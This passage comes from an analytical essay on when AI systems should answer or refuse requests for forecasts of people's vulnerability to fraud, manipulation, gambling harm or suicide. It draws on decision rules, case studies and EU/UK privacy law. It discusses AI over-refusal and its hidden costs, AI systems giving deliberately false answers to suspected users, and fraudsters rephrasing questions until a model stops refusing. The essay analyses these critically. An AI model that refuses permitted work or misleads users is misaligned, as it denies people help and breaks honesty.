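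Refusing whole topics would miss these differences. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes topic-based refusals of security questions for this reason, and proposes judging each request on several features that affect attackers and defenders differently. The same approach would suit fraud. A question about why widows are vulnerable and a request to rank 500 named widows by gullibility are on the same topic, but only the first helps many people protect themselves.

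### Messages that are hard to find but easy to use

The size of h also depends on how much work an answer saves. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives a mathematical reason to think that finding a persuasive message is the hard part. Suppose a persuader knows several true facts and chooses which of them to report. If R is the set of reported facts, the listener will believe a claim E with probability

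P(E given R) = P(E and every fact in R) ÷ P(every fact in R)

The persuader wants a set that raises this probability to some threshold, such as 80%.

Choosing which facts to report can be difficult because each fact can change what the others mean. If a caller knows Joan's account number, he seems more likely to work for her bank. If Joan also learns that criminals stole thousands of account numbers last month, the fact that he knows hers is much weaker evidence that he works there. The persuader therefore can't score each fact separately and report the best ones. Checking any one selection takes only a single calculation, but with 30 facts there are 2³⁰ possible selections, about a billion, and every extra fact doubles the number.

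Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Grastien (2025) showed in *Complexity Results of Persuasion* that the original proof contained an error. The proof used a threshold of 100%, which is an easy case. True facts can only rule possibilities out, so if all the facts together don't make the claim certain, no selection of them will.

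Grastien then gave a different proof that the general problem is hard. In it, each fact rules out some possibilities that count against the claim and some that support it. Grastien sets the threshold so that the persuader can reach it only by removing all the unfavourable possibilities that the facts can remove, while losing as few favourable ones as possible. To do this, the persuader must find a selection of facts that don't overlap, which means solving an NP-complete problem called "exact cover". In that problem, groups must be chosen from a collection so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen group.

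If searching for a persuasive message takes most of the effort, a system that supplies the finished message saves a malicious asker a lot of work, and the listener needs no effort to be persuaded. So h should be higher for an answer that identifies the best of 50 scam scripts than for one that explains why such scripts work. Checking a message is quick only if the persuader knows how the listener's beliefs will respond. The theorem assumes this knowledge, but real persuaders have to guess. A model that can predict the response lets them draft many messages and test them with little effort. But a health agency saves the same effort, so the result is a reason to raise b as well as h.

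The theorem also relies on assumptions that often fail in a fraud. The persuader must choose from a fixed set of facts, but a fraudster can invent new ones. The listener considers only what the persuader reports and doesn't wonder what is missing. The result describes the worst case, and Wojtowicz concedes that some cases are easy. Someone with 100 independent measurements who wants to make an average look high can report only the highest ones. The difficulty also depends on P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

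A fraudster needs only a good message, not the best possible one. When Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots send the most promising of several draft replies, this helped two open-weight models much more than leading commercial ones. This result is a better guide to h than the theorem, and it suggests that ranking helps a persuader less if they already have a strong model.

### Problems with the rule

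Nobody knows the true values of q, b and h. If b is 10 and h is somewhere from 50 to 5,000, the threshold could be anything from 17% to 0.2%. A developer can therefore pick a high h to justify refusing or a low h to justify selling the capability. The rule is most useful when all plausible values lead to the same conclusion, as they do for a question about how to block scam calls.

In less clear cases, a narrower answer may be better than either a full answer or a refusal. Suppose that for general advice on protecting a vulnerable parent, b is 7 and h is 20. The threshold is then 7 ÷ 27, or 26%, so a model could safely give that advice to a group in which 3% of askers are malicious, even though it should withhold an individual's score from the same group.

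A second problem is that open models may supply the same forecast. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse when researchers use it to justify publishing. They think each researcher should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise everyone can publish on the grounds that somebody else will. They would disregard even what others have already published. Their argument is a good answer to a developer who points to a model that a rival might release next year, but it seems too strict when anyone can already download the model, since withholding the forecast would not make that model unavailable.

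Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers, since many others have less skill and money. An open model has no access to Joan's bank records, so a bank that released her score couldn't defend itself by saying that such models exist.

Secrecy can also protect the people who already hold a forecast. Bostrom warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that insiders use secrets to get ahead. DraftKings has its elasticity scores even if chatbots refuse to estimate them. If chatbots refuse to help journalists and regulators work out which customers a casino is targeting, the casino's advantage grows. Public scrutiny should therefore count as part of b in the rule, which will often justify giving a regulator an answer that a marketing team shouldn't get.

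Refusals that each do little harm can add up to a large loss. If a developer believes that 3% of askers are malicious when the true figure is 1%, each refusal loses 9.9 units of benefit on average to prevent 5 units of harm. Over a million questions, the net loss is 4.9 million units. The developer may never notice this loss, because news outlets may report an AI-assisted fraud but won't report that a daughter didn't get useful advice.

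Developers can correct for this by measuring both kinds of mistake. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models handle security requests, uses this measure:

refusal quality = share of safe requests answered + share of risky requests refused − 1

A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that answers everything. But the measure gives equal weight to refusing a safe request and answering a risky one. A permissive model that answers 95% of safe requests and refuses 60% of risky ones scores 0.55, and so does a cautious model that answers 60% of safe requests and refuses 95% of risky ones. If b is 10 and h is 500, the permissive model does more good when 1% of requests are malicious, and the cautious model does more good when 3% are.

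### The unilateralist's curse

If one AI system refuses to help a fraudster, the fraudster can try another. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines cases where any one of several well-meaning agents can take a step that affects everyone. The agent with the most favourable estimate of its value acts, so the group acts too often even if nobody is selfish or biased.

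Suppose that releasing a tool for scoring people's susceptibility has a true value of −1, meaning that it would do more harm than good. Each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the value is positive. If N developers judge independently, the chance that at least one releases the tool is

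1 − 0.84ᴺ

which is about 50% for four developers and 58% for five. The open model that everyone else cites as a reason to stop refusing may exist only because one developer made a mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning, demand a higher estimated value before acting, or defer to a group decision. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), notes that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias. Its more practical example is a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons.

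The unilateralist's curse is weaker if developers allow for it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that a developer's choice matters only if nobody else has released the tool, and the others' restraint suggests that they think it harmful. Suppose 15 developers each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and the tool is harmful. If they all follow their impressions, the chance that someone releases it is 99%. If they all take the others' restraint into account, even those with a favourable impression will release it only about 15% of the time, and the chance falls to 43%. If they decided by majority vote, it would be less than 2%.

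Conformity has its own dangers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has generally been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The journalists and short sellers who correctly doubted Wirecard, for example, went against a national regulator.

One model answering millions of people poses a different problem, because the unilateralist's curse depends on separate judgements with independent errors. If 50 salespeople at a data broker each decide whether to sell a list, the most careless one can undo the caution of the other 49. Much the same training shapes a model's answers in every conversation, so the model tends to make the same mistake in all of them. Adding users doesn't make its policy more likely to be wrong, but it multiplies the damage if it is, whether the mistake is to answer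 or to refuse.

The curse can also work in reverse, when any one agent can block something good. A chatbot's answer may have to pass the developer's policy, the model's judgement, the rules of the business using it and an automatic filter. If each has an independent 16% chance of blocking a useful warning, Joan's daughter will miss it about half the time, and more often if a fifth safeguard is added.

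Repeated attempts can bring back the original curse even with a single model, because its replies vary and users can rephrase their questions. If the model refuses a request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, a fraudster who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting an answer, while Joan's daughter will probably give up after one or two. The developer can narrow this gap by making the model treat repeated attempts as a single request. It can also look for signs of misuse across millions of conversations, estimate q better than any individual could, and correct the policy for everyone at once.

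## Manipulation, honesty and the cost of withholding

A rule that weighs the benefit of an answer against its harm is easiest to apply when the harm is lost money. But someone can use a forecast to wrong a person without causing her any financial loss. Suppose a shop's software predicts that Joan is lonely on Sunday evenings and will agree to almost anything a friendly caller suggests. A salesman rings her then and sells her a good kettle at a fair price. She needed a kettle and likes this one, but she would probably be angry to learn why he rang when he did.

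### Influence that works around a person's judgement

Her anger makes sense if the salesman manipulated her. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They accept that this can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is to autonomy, which is roughly the ability to decide for reasons one would recognise as one's own.

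*Online Manipulation* (2019), by the same three philosophers, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Someone who persuades Joan gives her reasons openly and leaves the decision to her. A robber coerces her by taking away her acceptable alternatives, but she knows why she is handing over her purse. A manipulator leaves her thinking that the decision was her own. The salesman manipulated her by relying on her loneliness to make the sale, even though the kettle was worth the price.

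Companies have long exploited weaknesses that most people share, for example by charging $9.99 instead of $10. In *Digital Market Manipulation*, the legal scholar Ryan Calo (2014) argues that digital firms can also find the weaknesses of one particular customer, reach her at any hour and even trigger a weakness that she was not feeling. Tseng (2025), in *Making Vulnerability*, describes a 2013 study in which a marketing firm claimed that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised advertisers on how to use this. A company with a woman's phone data could look for the times when she feels least attractive, instead of relying on an average.

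Calo argues that this differs from what good salespeople have always done, because a company can record how millions of people respond and use the results on all of them, while a salesman can read only one customer at a time. Calo also answers the "no harm, no foul" objection, citing harms to privacy and autonomy as well as to people's finances. The shop, for example, used information about Joan against her in a way she had no reason to expect.

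The second objection still has some force. If Joan would have bought the same kettle on Monday, the salesman did her only a small wrong, and it would be silly to treat him like a fraudster. The wrong is more serious if he rings every Sunday, or if a company does the same to a million people. So the decision rule should count some harm even when nobody loses money, though often not much.

### An advertiser who hides nothing

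Suppose a company that makes diamonds from cremated ashes writes to people whose husbands or wives have just died. The company truthfully explains that it found their names in the death notices, that it writes in the first month because grieving people are more likely to buy, and that a stone costs $4,000.

If manipulation has to be hidden, this letter is not manipulative. Susser and colleagues could reply that a widow may read the explanation without noticing how grief is affecting her as she signs. But some readers will understand that effect and buy anyway, and the company still relies on their grief to sell a stone that many of them would not want a year later.

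Other philosophers think manipulation can be done openly. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks they should be. A guilt trip fits this description even when the victim recognises it. On another view, manipulation is careless influence, where the manipulator chooses a method because it works and doesn't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons. The diamond company chose the first month because sales are highest then, so its letter counts as manipulative on this view. A funeral director also advertises openly to the bereaved, but because they need a funeral that week.

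Neither view is fully satisfactory. A catchy jingle is careless influence, but few people would call it a serious wrong. A daughter who exaggerates a news story to frighten her mother into using a call blocker is manipulating her mother, even though she cares a great deal about her. On Noggle's view, the daughter is manipulative, but a salesman who sincerely believes that every widow ought to want a diamond might not be.

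An AI system can decide whether to rank 500 widows for the diamond company without settling this dispute. The secret version of the plan is wrong on all three views, and the open version exploits grief whether or not "manipulation" is the right word for it. So the company should not get the list just by promising to tell the widows why they were chosen. It matters more whether the asker wants to find the people who most need the product or those least able to refuse it.

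### Knowing, not knowing and keeping it private

Joan has a claim to know what others predict about her, because knowing may help her protect herself. American postal inspectors acted on this claim when they wrote to people who had sent money to suspected fraudsters. *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention, United States, 1999-2023* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) describes a letter explaining that several criminal organisations had probably put the recipient's details on a shared list. Without this warning, a recipient who suddenly received many prize letters might have thought they were lucky.

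Joan also has a claim not to be told her score. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, choose not to take the test that would show whether they will develop it. That choice is reasonable when the result could bring years of dread and no treatment. Joan's claim is weaker because she can reduce her risk of fraud by blocking unknown callers or asking her bank to delay large payments, but she may still prefer not to know.

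It is hard to offer someone this choice without revealing part of the answer. In 2017, Norway's state gambling company, Norsk Tipping, phoned some of its biggest losers and asked whether they wanted to hear how much they had lost. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) reports that the caller began by saying the company was contacting the customers who had lost most, "and you are one of them". By the time customers could decline to hear the exact figure, they already knew they were among the biggest losers. A bank could avoid this problem by asking all its customers when they open an account, before it has a score for any of them.

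Joan's third claim is to have the forecast kept from other people. Victims of fraud have already lost this protection. AARP's *When Fraud Hits Again and Again* describes criminals' lists of victims, which include bank details and personal facts, such as whether a man lives alone or has a white dog. People on the lists cannot get their names removed.

This third claim can conflict with the first. If the bank shows Joan her score in its app, a fraudster posing as the bank can persuade her to read it out. The claim can also conflict with her safety, because the fraud team needs to know that she is at risk before it can watch her account more closely. A forecast sometimes concerns more than one person. If Joan learns that she carries APOE4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, her daughter may learn something about her own risk that she never wanted to know.

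No fixed ranking of the three claims works in every case. Joan's claim to privacy is strongest against people who could profit from her weakness, and weaker against a nurse or fraud investigator who can help her and has a duty to keep the information confidential. Her claim not to know is a reason for them to be tactful, but not a good reason to leave her unprotected.

### A forecast used to prevent suicide

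A major argument against withholding predictions is that protective programmes would lose them too. Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run REACH VET, a programme that predicts which of its patients are most likely to die by suicide. Every month, the software calculates a risk score for everyone the VA has treated in the past two years. The original model used 61 variables from medical records, such as diagnoses, medication and previous suicide attempts.

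The programme flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility, about 6,300 people a month nationwide. A coordinator passes each name to a clinician, who reviews the patient's treatment and gets in touch. The clinician may offer more support or help write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways to cope and people to call. According to McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, clinicians were trying to contact 99% of flagged patients by September 2021, and 89% of those attempts succeeded.

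McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, tested whether this helped. For comparison, they ran the model on records from before the programme to find patients it would have flagged, because people often enter the top 0.1% during a crisis and would improve somewhat anyway. They also followed patients just below the threshold, before and after the programme began. The table gives the change in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt, from the six months before they entered their risk group to the six months after.

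| | Top 0.1% of risk | Just below the threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme existed | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The last column suggests that the programme reduced the share by 2 percentage points. After adjustment for age and sex, the estimate was 5 points, or one fewer patient with a recorded attempt for every 20 flagged. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two estimates differ so much, and the VA did not choose the flagged patients at random. Flagged patients were also 8 points more likely to get a new safety plan and had about 8 fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 patients.

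Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and found no association between the programme and suicide or death from any cause. They estimated an 8% reduction in suicide over two years, but the data were consistent with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients.

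The REACH VET programme seems to have reduced suicide attempts but not deaths, and this may be partly because its model was much better at predicting attempts. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, applied the original model to five months of 2018. On average, 179 patients died by suicide each month, and only 3.4 of them were in the flagged group. Preventing all 3.4 deaths would have reduced the monthly total by about 2%. However, about 5.2% of flagged patients attempted or died by suicide within 30 days, a rate 170 times that of other patients.

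The VA has used a new version of its suicide-risk model since June 2025. The new version draws on 650 predictors, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that it no longer uses race or ethnicity. It also counts military sexual trauma and violence by a partner as risk factors. Government Executive's *AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says* (2025) describes earlier reporting that the old model gave more weight to being a white man than to factors that mainly affect women. A woman whose score was too low for this reason would have missed the extra help without knowing it existed.

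REACH VET is good evidence against refusing to make susceptibility forecasts, since the VA could not have reached these patients without one, but it is much weaker evidence against restricting who sees them. The VA gives the names to staff who can offer treatment, and publishing them would not have helped anyone. Confidentiality is especially important for another VA tool, which, according to Government Executive (2025), identifies veterans who have access to a gun and are addicted to opioids.

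### Warnings for fraud victims and gamblers

*Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial of the American postal inspectors' letters. The 2,253 addresses in the trial came from envelopes that people had sent to suspected fraudsters. One group got no warning, a second got the letter, and a third got the letter and a series of mailings inviting them to become "Fraud Fighters" and help protect others. The inspectors then checked intercepted mail for about four months to see who sent money again.

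In the group with no warning, 28.6% paid again, compared with 26.2% of those who got one letter and 23.5% of those who got the whole series. The effect of the single letter could easily have been chance. The series prevented about one person in 20 from paying again, a difference that *Calling all fraud fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports as statistically significant. Some of the mailings arrived while the inspectors were still counting payments, so the trial does not show how long the benefit lasts.

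An earlier experiment suggests that some warnings wear off quickly. In the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, volunteers phoned past victims of telemarketing fraud to warn them about a scam, and a researcher later called with a fake offer of a government grant. A warning about the same scam helped after two weeks but not after four. A warning about a different scam still helped after four weeks, perhaps because it taught people to be suspicious more generally.

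The postal inspectors chose whom to warn without AI, using the simple forecast that people who have paid a fraudster will pay again. Fraudsters rely on the same forecast. Inspectors had seized the databases of four mail frauds, with records of nearly 1.4 million victims. The 9% of victims who had paid more than 20 times provided 62% of the fraudsters' income.

Norsk Tipping also used a simple record, its customers' losses over the past year. It took 3,009 people from the 0.5% who had lost most and randomly assigned them to a phone call, a letter or no contact. Jonsson and colleagues report that expected losses (the amount bet multiplied by the house's advantage) fell over the following year by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the no-contact group. The calls lasted six minutes on average. These figures cover only cases where both the call and the letter got through,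 and people who answer the phone may be readier to change, so the effect on all heavy losers was probably smaller.

DraftKings shelved its model of gambling harm, saying the approach was not evidence-based, but Norsk Tipping's calls worked without a model of harm. The two trials therefore support using forecasts to protect people, and also show that a simple forecast is sometimes enough.

### Who keeps the forecasts when the public cannot get them

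Refusals also affect people unequally. If every public chatbot refused to estimate people's susceptibility, Joan's daughter and a local charity would go without those estimates, while casinos and social media platforms kept their own forecasts. *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice* (Martin, 2022) describes how data companies search pooled records for signs that someone is ill, addicted or in financial distress. Marketers can use those signs to steer that person. AI developers would also still be able to make such predictions, since a company that trains a model to refuse can usually run a version that doesn't. Fraudsters would still have their lists of past victims, like those described in the National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025).

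This is a serious objection to withholding, but letting everyone request forecasts would not give everyone equally good ones. A chatbot working only from what Joan's daughter types will make a worse forecast than a platform with ten years of data on Joan's behaviour. The chatbot's forecast could still be good enough for a fraudster, so open access might leave the platform's advantage almost intact while making fraud easier.

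Joan would benefit more from seeing what the platform predicts about her, or from having software that acts on her behalf. Van Loo (2026) notes that some laws have begun to require dominant businesses to give third-party "digital helpers" access to data. With access to Joan's phone records and messages, a helper could learn that she is most easily persuaded on Sunday evenings and send unknown callers to voicemail until Monday. To do this, it would need to predict very well when she is susceptible, so a helper that secretly took commissions from salespeople would be more dangerous than any salesperson. Anyone who builds such a helper should have a duty to act only in Joan's interest.

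Journalists and regulators can often work from group-level results, such as the share of a casino's bonuses that goes to people who have tried to stop gambling. A system can provide these results without naming anyone.

### Refusing openly or answering badly

Openly declining to give a forecast is honest, unlike giving a deliberately bad one. The bad forecast may seem better at stopping fraudsters, because a fraudster who is refused will look elsewhere, while one who gets a wrong answer may waste time on it.

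But the system will often deceive honest people. Suppose 30 of 1,000 askers are malicious, and the system correctly suspects 24 of them. If it also wrongly suspects 5% of the 970 honest askers, or about 49 people, then two-thirds of those who get a false forecast are honest. If Joan's daughter is one of them and hears that her mother is at low risk, she may not bother with a call blocker. If the system had openly refused to answer, she would at least have known to ask the bank.

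Deliberately bad forecasts also make good ones harder to trust. Once people know that a system sometimes misleads users it classifies as untrustworthy, nobody can fully rely on its answers, because users can't tell how it has classified them.

Kant argued in 1797 that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Most people disagree, and if you knew that a caller was about to rob someone, you could reasonably lie to him. An AI system is seldom that certain of a user's intentions, and refusing to answer usually protects the victim just as well as lying.

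A harder objection is that an honest refusal can give away the answer. Suppose 10% of a bank's customers are at high risk, and a chatbot tells the truth about low-risk customers but refuses to discuss high-risk ones. A fraudster can then ask about every customer and keep the names that produce a refusal. If the chatbot also refuses for a share r of low-risk customers, the chance that a refusal means high risk is

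0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × r)

| Share of low-risk customers it refuses to discuss (r) | Chance that a refusal means high risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

When r is 100%, a refusal reveals nothing about the customer, because the chance is still 10%, as it was before anyone asked. The system should therefore decide whether to refuse based on the type of question and who is asking, before it considers the answer. American intelligence agencies use the same method when they "neither confirm nor deny" that a record exists. This works only if they also say it when there is no record.

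A uniform refusal still shows that the system treats the question as sensitive, but a fraudster can do little with that. The refusal also keeps useful answers from honest people. The chatbot can't reassure a worried son that his father is at low risk, because its refusals in other cases would then reveal who is at higher risk.

### When people ask about themselves

Most reasons for withholding Joan's score are much weaker if Joan herself asks for it. Manipulation is wrong largely because it interferes with people's ability to make their own decisions, and so would hiding her weak points from her. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that it is acceptable to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. If the man knows about the danger and the risk is only to himself, Mill thought others should warn him but let him decide. There is time to warn Joan, so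 giving her the information is better than protecting her from it.

The answer could upset her, or make her careless if the score is low, which is a reason to explain the forecast well. A good answer would give her the 12% with its uncertainty range, explain that most people with similar scores reported no fraud, and suggest precautions. If she asks only how to avoid scams, the system can give the advice without volunteering the number.

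Suicide is the most difficult case. Someone who asks an AI system how likely they are to kill themselves may be in immediate danger, and a number could frighten or falsely reassure them. The system should first ask whether they are safe and help them reach someone who can support them. It can also explain that these forecasts are poor guides to any one person. Even in REACH VET's highest-risk group, only about one patient in 1,850 died by suicide within 30 days.

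A fraudster could also pretend to be Joan. If the system uses only what the user types, he must already know the facts about her, and he gains only the system's interpretation of them. That could still help him choose which story to try on her, so the system should be more careful if one user claims to be several pensioners in an afternoon. A bank that holds Joan's records should confirm her identity before showing her a score, but if she passes the check and still wants to know, the bank should tell her.

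## What privacy and consumer law allows

In the European Union and the UK, the bank would usually be legally required to show Joan her score if she asked, and it could not freely share it with anyone else. Both rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the UK kept in slightly altered form after leaving. It is less clear when a company may make such a forecast or use it to sell her things.

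### Is a prediction personal data?

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's script, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that personal data includes opinions and assessments. Joan's 12% is an assessment of her, so it is her personal data even if it is wrong.

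Many other forecasts fall outside the GDPR. A finding that widows in their seventies respond well to evening calls describes a group, and becomes personal data only when a company uses it to score an individual like Joan. The GDPR also doesn't protect companies, so it doesn't cover a security rating of a hospital's network or a forecast that a hotel chain will run out of cash, though it does cover the same forecast about a self-employed plumber.

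The GDPR exempts people acting for purely personal reasons. Joan's daughter can ask a chatbot about her mother without having to comply with it, although the company that runs the chatbot still has to.

California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour or abilities. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can demand to see these inferences even if the business drew them from public records. The business can keep its algorithm secret, but it has to disclose what it inferred. The law applies only to businesses that are large or handle a lot of personal data, so it would not cover a small-time fraudster, who would be unlikely to obey it anyway.

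### When a prediction counts as sensitive

The GDPR has stricter rules for data revealing certain traits, including health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific justification to use such data.

In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to traits that someone could work out from other information (case C-184/20). A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his interests, including his partner's name, for publication online. The court held that the name was sensitive data because readers could deduce his sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, a model that infers from Facebook likes that a man is gay produces sensitive data.

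The stricter rules can apply even when the inference is uncertain. In 2024 the court ruled that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data, although customers might be buying for somebody else. Under UK regulators' guidance, the stricter rules also apply when a company deliberately infers a sensitive trait, however weak the statistics are.

Almost any data can reveal something sensitive if a model is good enough. Joan's shopping might reveal diabetes, and her spelling might reveal early dementia. The courts have not said how likely an inference must be before the stricter rules apply. A fraud score based on memory problems would probably count as health data, but one based on how often she enters competitions probably would not. Loneliness is not on the list, though a loneliness score might count if it also revealed depression.

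### May a company make the score and act on it?

Every use of personal data needs a lawful ground. For marketing, a company usually relies on consent or on its own "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the person's. It must also treat people fairly, and it normally can't collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. If someone objects to profiling for direct marketing, the company has to stop.

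Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that the person explicitly consents to, that a contract requires, or that national or EU law authorises. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which the law may authorise such decisions, which should help a bank that automatically holds suspicious payments from Joan's account.

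SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score predicting whether a loan applicant would repay, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to it because it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it (case C-634/21). Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA could claim that it had made no decision.

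The ruling could apply to anyone who sells scores, but only if the result significantly affects the person scored. Refusing someone a loan clearly does. EU regulators say that targeted advertising usually doesn't, but that it can if the advertiser exploits a known vulnerability, for example by repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. By that reasoning, repeatedly offering casino bonuses to a person trying to stop gambling could also qualify.

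The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22. Companies can now make significant decisions automatically in more cases if they tell people and let them ask for a human review, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

### Sky Betting and the gambler's consent

An English case has tested whether a problem gambler can validly consent to marketing. The claimant, anonymised as RTM, was a customer of Sky Betting and Gaming and had overcome his gambling problem by early 2019. The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) describes how, in the two years before that, the company profiled him, mainly from his transactions, and sent him targeted marketing. He sued, arguing that this had caused him to gamble and lose more.

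When RTM activated his account in April 2017, he clicked "accept and close" on a banner about cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. He got no direct marketing until July, when the company recorded that he had opted in. In 2018 a new process made customers scroll through the terms and a privacy notice, tick boxes to confirm that they had read and accepted them, and choose whether to keep receiving marketing. According to the company's records, RTM ticked every box and kept the marketing on, but he said he had not read the privacy policy.

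In January 2025 the High Court ruled that RTM had not validly consented. Mrs Justice Collins Rice held that the company needed evidence that he had understood and wanted what he agreed to, or had at least freely chosen not to find out. She found that he had done neither. He had clicked the buttons to get on with gambling, and his interest in the marketing was closely tied to his addiction. She accepted that the 2018 process would probably produce valid consent from most customers, and that her conclusion about RTM might be finely balanced.

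The Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the decision in April 2026. It held that a company must show that the customer outwardly signalled agreement, and that the signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A judge decides these points from the dealings between the company and the customer and their general relationship, so a particular customer's addiction is irrelevant. The court thought companies could not comply with any other test, because they would have no way to know, for example, that a customer had ticked a box because of a blackmailer.

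Sky Betting and the UK's data protection regulator had both suggested a compromise, that an addiction would affect consent if the company knew or should have known about it. The court rejected this test. But Lord Justice Warby suggested that using someone's data might still be unfair, and therefore unlawful, if the company knew or should have known that something was compromising their ability to choose. RTM had not argued this, so the court did not decide it. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective, not subjective* (2026) notes that the remarks may have made a different argument possible.

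RTM's claims of unfairness are still unresolved. The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that the court gave him permission on 28 September 2026 for part of a further appeal. He had applied to appeal on whether consent has a subjective element and on two procedural questions.

The Court of Appeal's test is much easier for companies to apply, but it makes consent a weak protection for vulnerable people. Someone who would click anything to keep gambling can still give valid consent on a well-designed form. A fairness rule would protect that person better. It would also give companies less reason to shelve a model of gambling harm, as DraftKings did, since a court could still ask what the company should have known from the customer's bets.

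Suing a gambling company for negligence is also difficult. Luke Ashton died by suicide in 2021, and an inquest heard that Betfair's software had rated him a low-risk customer. His family sued Betfair and lost in November 2026, and the court refused to turn the gambling regulator's code into a duty of care (Tupikova, 2026, *High Court Dismisses Ashton Negligence Claim Against Betfair*). The barristers' chambers 3VB regards the judgment as important guidance on when a gambling company must take care to prevent psychiatric injury (Andrews, 2026, *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care*).

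### What Joan can find out

Under the GDPR, Joan can ask any organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, including any score it has given her. Exceptions apply, for example when disclosure would help criminals evade a bank's checks. If the organisation makes significant automated decisions about her, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the check worked, Dun & Bradstreet claimed that this was a trade secret. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in terms an ordinary person could understand, how it had used the customer's data to reach the result (case C-203/22). A complicated formula would not be enough. One way to explain a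 result is to show how different data would have changed it.

For the six-question fraud scale, a good explanation might be: "Your answers gave you 10 points, which means a risk of about 12%. With 8 points, it would have been about 5%." Joan could then check whether the bank had recorded her answers correctly. If a company says a full explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. A country can't let companies refuse all such requests.

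The law therefore gives Joan a much stronger claim to her score than it gives anyone else. She can request it without explaining why, while the bank needs a lawful ground to share it with a stranger. She usually has to ask for the score to receive it, so she can avoid learning it if she would rather not know.

American credit reporting law follows this pattern less closely. It limits who can buy a report on someone and lets people see their own files, but agencies can leave out most risk scores other than credit scores. An insurer could therefore receive a prediction about Joan that the law gives her no right to see.

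The GDPR's right of access covers information that an organisation already holds about a person, and does not oblige anyone to make a new forecast. A chatbot that refuses to estimate how easily a user could be persuaded does not breach this right. But if the company behind the chatbot has already stored a note that the user seems easily persuaded, the user can normally demand to see it.

### The EU bans on manipulation and exploitation

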